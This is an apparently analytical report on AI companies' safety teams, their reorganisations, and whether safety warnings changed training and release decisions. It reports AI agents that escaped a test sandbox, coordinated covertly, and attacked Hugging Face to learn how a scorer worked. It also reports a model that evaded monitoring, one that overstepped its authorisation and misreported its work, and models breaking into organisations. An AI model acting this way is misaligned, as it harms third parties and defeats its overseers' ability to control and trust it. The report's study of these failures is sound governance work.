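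The lack of a catastrophe so far is a little reassuring. Suppose there have been 30,000 independent incidents and none led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the average chance that an incident turns into one is then probably below one in 10,000. But many incidents repeat the same failure, so the record is weaker evidence than 30,000 independent incidents would be, and incidents involving more capable models may be more dangerous.

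### When pay depends on the measure

A measure usually becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. At BP's Texas City refinery, injury rates counted towards bonuses. Consultants who studied the refinery shortly before the explosion found that managers paid more attention to individual safety because it affected their record while they were in the job. An accident caused by putting off maintenance might happen under a later manager. BP raised the site's bonuses even though three people had died there in 2004. According to the 2005 safety plan, the site left some incidents unreported "in fear of consequences". In aviation, an international rule meant to avoid this problem is that investigators should examine near misses without assigning blame.

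BP also tracked the share of process safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an audit, that the refinery completed on time. The rate was 95% in 2002. BP removed this figure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79%. The bonus may have made people do the work. But the consultants warned of a habit of ticking boxes, so it may instead have encouraged people to mark unfinished tasks as complete. The completion rates can't show which explanation is right.

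An AI company's safety team could game the other measures too. If its bonus depends on having few precursors, it will be tempted to classify doubtful events as harmless. If it gets paid for finding incidents, it can report hundreds of trivial ones. A team judged by its Brier score can do well by sticking to obvious questions, since twenty correct forecasts at 99% give a nearly perfect score of 0.0001. If the team has predicted that a model will lack a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to test for that ability thoroughly, so someone else should decide whether the forecast came true.

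Planted faults stop being a useful test if the team learns to recognise the style of whoever plants them. A team can make its decision log look good by asking for small changes that managers are happy to make, and managers can look cooperative by proposing a reckless plan and then letting the team talk them out of it.

| Measure | Link of the chain it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors | Whether exposure to harm changes | Depends on a good model of how accidents happen |
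| Frequent small harms | Whether outcomes change, but only minor ones | Misleads if large accidents have different causes |
| Scored forecasts | Whether the team learns something true | Says almost nothing about very rare events |
| Planted faults | Whether the team notices a danger | Covers only dangers that someone has imagined |
| Decision logs | Whether advice reaches managers and changes decisions | A changed decision may not be a better one |

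## Which planning and safety teams have AI companies created and dissolved?

A safety team has to last some years before anyone can score its forecasts or learn much from its decision log. Several OpenAI teams haven't lasted that long. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams whose job was to think ahead about advanced AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had closed a fourth, the Preparedness team, but OpenAI denies closing it. Much of the work continued under other managers, so people mainly disagree about whether it needs its own team.

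### Who is responsible for safety at OpenAI

Technical teams do most of the daily work. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described researchers who try to make AI systems follow human intent, and platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor how people use the models and act against those who break the rules. By August 2026 it also had separate leaders for cyber risks, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI. OpenAI didn't name these leaders but said they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In September, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentioned a newly appointed head of alignment research, Kai Chen. Researchers who see a model misbehave report it to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate.

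OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group recommends safeguards for a model but has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed its safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a major loss for the public, writes that the committee "supposedly" has this power. The committee can use this power only if it hears about a danger, and the company's leaders brief it on safety tests. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when they had to rely on the shuttle programme's figures.

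OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. But it says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. That could be loose wording, but it doesn't promise that either body sees every decision.

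Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI also planned an advisory Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. Three former OpenAI employees have listed a Mission Advisory Council among the bodies that oversee safety, but did not explain what it can do.

### How other companies have arranged it

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 to oversee its safety framework. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer, so one person helped run the research and enforce the limits on it. Google DeepMind described two councils in April 2025. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The other council reviews the company's projects more broadly.

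Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into the group that built its generative AI products. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, proposed in a February 2025 draft framework to make individual employees "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular risks. Both companies may have changed these arrangements since.

In September 2026, all five companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company with very few safety staff can still have a nominal board committee.

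### Superalignment and the missing computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* attributes Leike's resignation to underinvestment in safety and tensions with leadership. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

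The promise was vague enough for both sides to claim they were right. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If its total then grew fivefold, that would be only 4% of the new total. The company could also have planned to deliver most of it later. But this wouldn't explain why it refused requests in the first year, if Fortune's sources were right that it did.

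Superalignment is a poor test of whether dedicated teams work, because it lasted ten months of a planned four years and apparently received much less equipment than OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI continued its safety work after it closed the team. Later in May, it announced a Safety and Security Committee, which would first spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards. The announcement listed separate heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems, Alignment Science and Security.

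### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, so it was more like a foresight team than a safety team. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the other members to different teams.

Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely, be more independent, and have more influence on policy, which he thought he could do from outside. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, but he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree, so his departure wasn't simply a protest. His reasons do show a weakness of internal foresight teams. A company may restrict what they publish, and outsiders may discount the rest because the company pays them.

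OpenAI had set up the Mission Alignment team the month before. Its six or seven members helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and called this a routine reorganisation. It made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist, with the job of studying how the world would change in response to AI.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August, so he was chief futurist for about six months at most. Shell's scenario team had years to persuade the company's managers, but most of them didn't act on its warning about oil. A futurist without a large team would probably need at least as long. No public record shows which decisions Achiam advised on, so outsiders can't tell whether he changed any.

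### How safety came under research

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over as interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

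Whether the merger weakened the safety teams depends largely on what Glaese is responsible for. If she is judged on finishing models quickly, she has the same conflict of interest as the shuttle managers who decided how much safety checking to buy. If she is judged equally on the models' safety, she may be able to solve problems that two separate executives would only argue about. Heidecke's job had already combined research on training safer models with tests for dangerous abilities, so research and testing weren't sharply separated before the merger.

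### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

Of OpenAI's teams, the Preparedness team came closest to being a complete planning unit. The first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, made the team responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting catastrophic risks. The team was also to run safety drills, help arrange outside audits and send the Safety Advisory Group regular reports, which would include safeguards recommended by other teams.

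In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI had hired the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February. He moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the leaders responsible for each risk all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

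The two accounts agree that separate people now lead on separate risks, but disagree on whether these people still form a team. If they answer to Jain for this work, as OpenAI says, she can still combine their findings and see the overall risk. But the company didn't say who now does the work that spans several risks, such as the forecasts, drills and combined reports.

Later versions of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may provide better evidence than either account. The May 2026 version, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. That version predates the reported break-up, so it can't settle the dispute. But OpenAI has promised to publish material changes within 30 days, with its reasons. If a later version drops the post, that would support the Financial Times's account.

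### Three dismissals and four outside assessors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the company's oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two had worked on monitoring models' written reasoning, which can reveal an intent to misbehave.

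OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak gave a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said managers had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation investigating the attack. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and he believed he was really fired for warning that models were becoming harder to monitor.

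Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. But even a justified dismissal can silence other people if they don't know which rule their colleague broke. Korbak and colleagues say the company was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, which would make the rules even harder to know. The safety teams could keep all their remaining staff and still pass on fewer warnings. David Robinson later resigned and criticised the company's culture. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls him the head of safety, a title OpenAI had given Jain in August.

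On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would provide "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

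Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

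The assessors provide assurance but don't replace internal audit. Their tasks concern models, tests and safeguards, and none that ITPro lists includes checking whether a safety team's warning reached the people who decide on a launch.

### Should safety staff sit together or with the engineers?

The best reason to spread safety staff among other teams is that they learn about dangers sooner. A biologist who works beside the people training a model will hear when they change its training data, while a central team may still be testing last month's version. She can also ask a colleague to fix a problem that afternoon, without writing a report. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that no one acts on.

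Engineers may also take more care if they can't leave safety to someone else, which would avoid the moral licensing that may have affected banks. TNW adds that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams and called it an improvement. This is weak evidence, because managers rarely call their own reorganisations mistakes.

The main argument for a dedicated team is that its members can object more safely. If the biologist reports to the manager responsible for launching the model, she has to tell the person who sets her pay that the launch should wait. Boeing's certification engineers were in a similar position. Her manager can also move her temporarily to product work whenever a deadline approaches. Few outsiders would notice if ten specialists on different teams each lost half their time for safety work, but outsiders would notice if the company closed a named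 team of five.

A dedicated team can also find dangers that involve more than one specialty. Suppose the cyber specialist finds that a new model is good at breaking into computers, but not good enough to require extra safeguards. The specialist in AI self-improvement finds that the model can work alone for several days, which is also just below her limit. Both approve the model. Someone who saw both results might worry that the model could keep trying to break into computers for days without supervision.

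These arguments concern two separate choices: where safety staff work and who controls their jobs. Working alongside engineers mainly helps safety staff find dangers, while having a separate manager mainly helps them get decisions changed. A company can get both benefits if its safety specialists work in the engineering teams but the head of safety sets their pay and priorities. OpenAI's account of its risk leaders could describe such an arrangement. Since July, however, its head of safety has reported to an executive who also runs research, so safety and research may not be managed separately above her level.

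### What the dates can and can't show

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment | Both leaders resigned; training began on its next main model |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness | Its leader resigned |
| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment | Preparedness got a new head |
| 10 July 2026 (reported) | Merged safety and research | Its head of safety systems left; its agents attacked Hugging Face |
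| End of July 2026 (disputed) | Split up Preparedness | It had just disclosed its agents' role in the attack; it was preparing to sell shares to the public |

The July merger is very unlikely to have caused the attack on Hugging Face. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, and OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July, so the new reporting line had little time to have any effect. Not For Private Gain traces the problem to training two months earlier. The merger can't have been a response to the attack either, since OpenAI discovered its agents' role only on 20 July.

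In early August, shortly after the reported break-up of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber abilities. The timing alone could equally suggest that closing the team made the company more careful. TNW accepts that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, and notes that OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision.

OpenAI reorganises its safety work so often that many incidents will happen near a reorganisation by chance. The 28 months from May 2024 to August 2026 include the four closures or reported closures, the July merger and the creation of Mission Alignment in September 2024. Twelve of those months had one of these changes or were next to a month that did, so an incident in a randomly chosen month would have had a 43% chance of falling in one of the twelve. Stan's count implies that there was at least one earlier merger, which might raise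 the figure.

Departures make the sequence even harder to interpret. Both teams that OpenAI closed in 2024 lost their leaders around the time they closed. OpenAI may have closed them because nobody suitable was left to run them, in which case they might have continued if their leaders had stayed. Or the leaders may have left because OpenAI had already stopped supporting the work, in which case keeping the teams open might have achieved little without more support.

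Commercial pressure could also lead to both reorganisations and incidents. A company that hurries to release models may trim its safety teams and have more incidents, even if the trimming doesn't cause any of them. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit in November that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show how much the safety teams' structure mattered.

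OpenAI also closes teams unrelated to safety. In November 2026 it split up its robotics team and moved the staff into research and product groups, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Altman had told employees to abandon "side quests" as the company prepared to go public. The robotics closure makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety teams, but it is only one case. A better test would be whether safety teams closed more often than other teams of similar size and age.

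The reported refusal to give Superalignment more computing power is stronger evidence than any of these dates, because it concerns what the team needed to do its work. Teams also need time, and these had little of it. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about 17, and Scandinaro had run Preparedness for about five months when, according to the Financial Times, it closed. If a new head makes ten forecasts about the next year's models and changes jobs after five months, most of the forecasts will still be unresolved, and his successor may feel no responsibility for them.

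## Have AI companies' safety teams changed training and release decisions?

AI companies' safety teams seem to have changed a release decision at least once. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers found that the model overstepped its instructions. But most of the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 came after their AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers or escaped from a restricted environment. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face but didn't act on them well enough to prevent it.

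### How a test result is supposed to stop a model

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. For each danger it covers, such as cyberattacks, the company defines in advance how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. It then tests each new model and applies the safeguards for the level the model has reached.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

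A threshold set in advance helps a safety team because, unlike NASA's engineers with *Columbia*, the team doesn't have to prove that a particular launch will cause harm. But someone still has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and at OpenAI the leaders make the final decision.

Frameworks may also barely cover models that a company never sells. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only.

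A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The usual argument for such a condition is that careless companies will overtake a careful one that stops. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have the lead it requires for a pause. Whether an alarming test result leads to a pause could now depend on how well a rival is doing.

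### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. For the test, it switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. Agents running on two of the models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

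*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

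The test encouraged cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI's incident report describes three earlier occasions when its staff noticed something wrong. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents taking the cyber test and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

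On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained control of it. The responders took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Each of these warnings failed at a different point. The leaders who handled the July alarm were unaware of what the team had seen in May. The June alert reached people who could have recommended stopping the test, but they didn't. The July alert changed what OpenAI did, but the company's repairs left the agents with other ways out. Staff detected something every time, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

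Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack. That was about eight weeks after the internal team first saw the message board.

### Why the warnings didn't stop the tests

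One cause was that OpenAI's monitoring focused on the wrong places. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had monitored the uses it considered riskiest, such as internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, but not every test or training run in which models could use tools. Staff may also have had too much to watch. Shepparton News, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data.

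Responsibility also seems to have been unclear. The security staff who responded in July treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired it. Someone who studies how models behave might have worried more about why hundreds of agents were cooperating against their instructions. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can decide to pause an activity, which suggests that not everyone knew these things at the time.

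Not For Private Gain called the incident the most significant test yet of OpenAI's safety governance. But the board safety committee's power to delay releases would have helped little, because nobody was planning to release the research model.

Almost everything outsiders know about these organisational failures comes from OpenAI. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered mainly 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. They spent six days at the company and took no payment. They let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, but said they had noted any important removals. They had planned to stay for two days, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that carried a copy of the report. Another commenter argued that such a limited investigation would fail if a company faced a much more serious problem.

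OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This claim warrants caution because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring's detection of this kind of behaviour, and it is easier to design an alarm for an accident that has already happened. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and the on-call staff in June didn't recommend stopping it.

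### Pauses that followed an incident

Immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and announced the pause on 18 August. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

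OpenAI gave inconsistent reasons for the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In a post on the same day, it cited both the attack and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber abilities. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the attack to strengthen its infrastructure. The pause was probably mainly a reaction to the attack, though the tests of Astra may have made it longer or stricter.

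OpenAI would presumably have kept training if nothing had happened, but it hasn't published the original schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost. Monitoring continues after the pause, and the company estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

The more important change may be in who can halt work or block a model. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive an alert of the most serious kind and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models before employees use them. This gives the people who run the evaluation more power than they had in June, provided senior managers don't routinely overrule them.

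An early test of the new rules came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than in the summer, when more than three weeks passed between the June alert and the end of the tests. But if this was the most serious kind of alert, the run should have stopped within about half an hour unless staff had shown that the alert was false.

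OpenAI then paused all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, so the full pause lasted between six and 11 days. Before restarting, it blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. The September agent did no reported harm, so this is also an example of a company taking a precursor seriously.

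It is less clear how much safer the pause made OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood Research had not checked the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

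Anthropic's pauses that summer also followed an incident. On 30 July, the company announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Its staff found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In mid-August, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company hasn't said that anyone at Anthropic asked for this before the break-ins.

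OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case involving a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. When a limited group of employees tried the model, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This case is harder to classify because the pause was both a reaction to a problem that had occurred only inside the company and a way of preventing bigger ones.

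### How testing restricted GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had rated the model Critical. In the tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

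OpenAI released the model on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with plans to give more people access later for defensive work. It also accepted some inconvenience for ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

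This decision followed the published framework more closely than any other in 2026. OpenAI had defined the threshold, evaluators found that the model might have crossed it, and the company restricted the model before anyone was known to have misused it. It is less certain what the company would have done otherwise. It says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it never published a release date. The restrictions might also have been looser if Hugging Face hadn't been attacked a few weeks earlier.

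The decision to release Astra depended on OpenAI's own judgment that the safeguards were sufficient, and the evidence that they were is mixed. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack. OpenAI may have improved the model most on the type of misbehaviour it already knew about.

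OpenAI's researchers also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When they told it to evade the company's monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, reasoning that it had evaded monitoring mainly when instructed to and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall. The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that the same launch can be a success for one group of safety researchers and a disappointment for another. Korbak says he had warned about the trend toward harder-to-monitor models before OpenAI dismissed him.

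### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of a safety warning changing a release decision. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had abandoned the release after researchers flagged problems during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

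GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't identify. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, confirmed on the record that the company had shelved the release, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

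Researchers inside the company raised the concern before any customer had used the model, and OpenAI changed a specific plan. OpenAI also gave up something it wanted. Jain said the new model was less likely to abandon hard tasks, and that safety and alignment involve a trade-off.

But the safety researchers may not deserve all the credit. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so a product manager who cared only about sales might have delayed the model too. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, which made it easier to delay a successor. The September training pause was still in force, so managers had just seen what an agent that exceeded its permissions could do.

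The reported failures also concerned how the model behaved, whereas the cyber thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are based on what a model can do. The decision therefore seems to have rested on a separate standard that OpenAI hasn't published in detail. Without knowing the two evaluations or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the company would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

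### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

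According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said he could extend the six-week delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions only the training delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

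This delay is better evidence that a chief executive can slow a company down than that a safety team can. Amodei didn't attribute it to a particular test or to a warning from his staff, although they may well have warned him. He had also called publicly for a slower pace in September, so he would have looked inconsistent if he hadn't slowed down. Since the February revision, the decision to pause depends more on what Anthropic's leaders think at the time and less on a rule that a safety team could cite.

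### Would the companies have slowed down anyway?

| Decision in 2026 | Who raised the concern | Original plan | What changed | How to class it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's evaluators and experts | Release on an unpublished date | Later release, with restricted cyber features | Acted on a warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers | Release in October | No release in October | Acted on a warning |
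| Anthropic's November delay | Its chief executive, possibly others | Training from November | Training from January | Acted on a general concern |
| OpenAI's August pause | Staff investigating the attack, and Astra's evaluators | Continued training | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run | Mainly reacted to an incident |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Not disclosed | Continued tests and training | Halts, some lasting several weeks | Reacted to an incident |
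| OpenAI's September pause | Staff alerted by monitoring software | Continued training | Pause until 1 October | Reacted to a minor incident |
| OpenAI's cyber tests, May to July | An internal team and security responders | Continued tests | Repairs and a short interruption | Missed |

Readers can't use the table to estimate how often managers act on their safety teams' warnings, because companies choose which decisions to announce. Suppose a company's safety staff give 20 serious warnings in a year, and managers act on eight and overrule 12. The company announces six of the eight because they make it look responsible. Only one of the 12 becomes public, after an accident. Outsiders then see managers acting on six of seven warnings, or 86%, when the true rate is 40%.

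News coverage can also understate a safety team's influence, because a team that gets a dangerous feature removed early in development may never appear in the news. But companies have stronger reasons to hide warnings they ignored than dangerous features they removed. KTVU reported that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

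Outside pressure was also unusually high. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls*). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to avoid another scandal but also to keep releasing products. By mid-September, the heads of both companies had called for a slower pace. A safety team that persuaded its company that month might not have been able to do so a year earlier.

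Still, outside pressure can't fully explain the GPT-6.1 case. It may have made OpenAI's managers more willing to cancel a release, but it gave them no reason to cancel one model rather than another. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and held back its successor within the same month, under much the same pressure, and the main difference the company cited was what its researchers had found in tests. This is fairly good evidence that the tests mattered, though it doesn't show that a separate safety team had to run them.

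The missed warnings are harder to compare across companies, because similar ones elsewhere may never have become public. The public learned about the advice to keep the June test running only because OpenAI's agents later attacked a company and the company noticed.

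## How should an internal safety team be designed?

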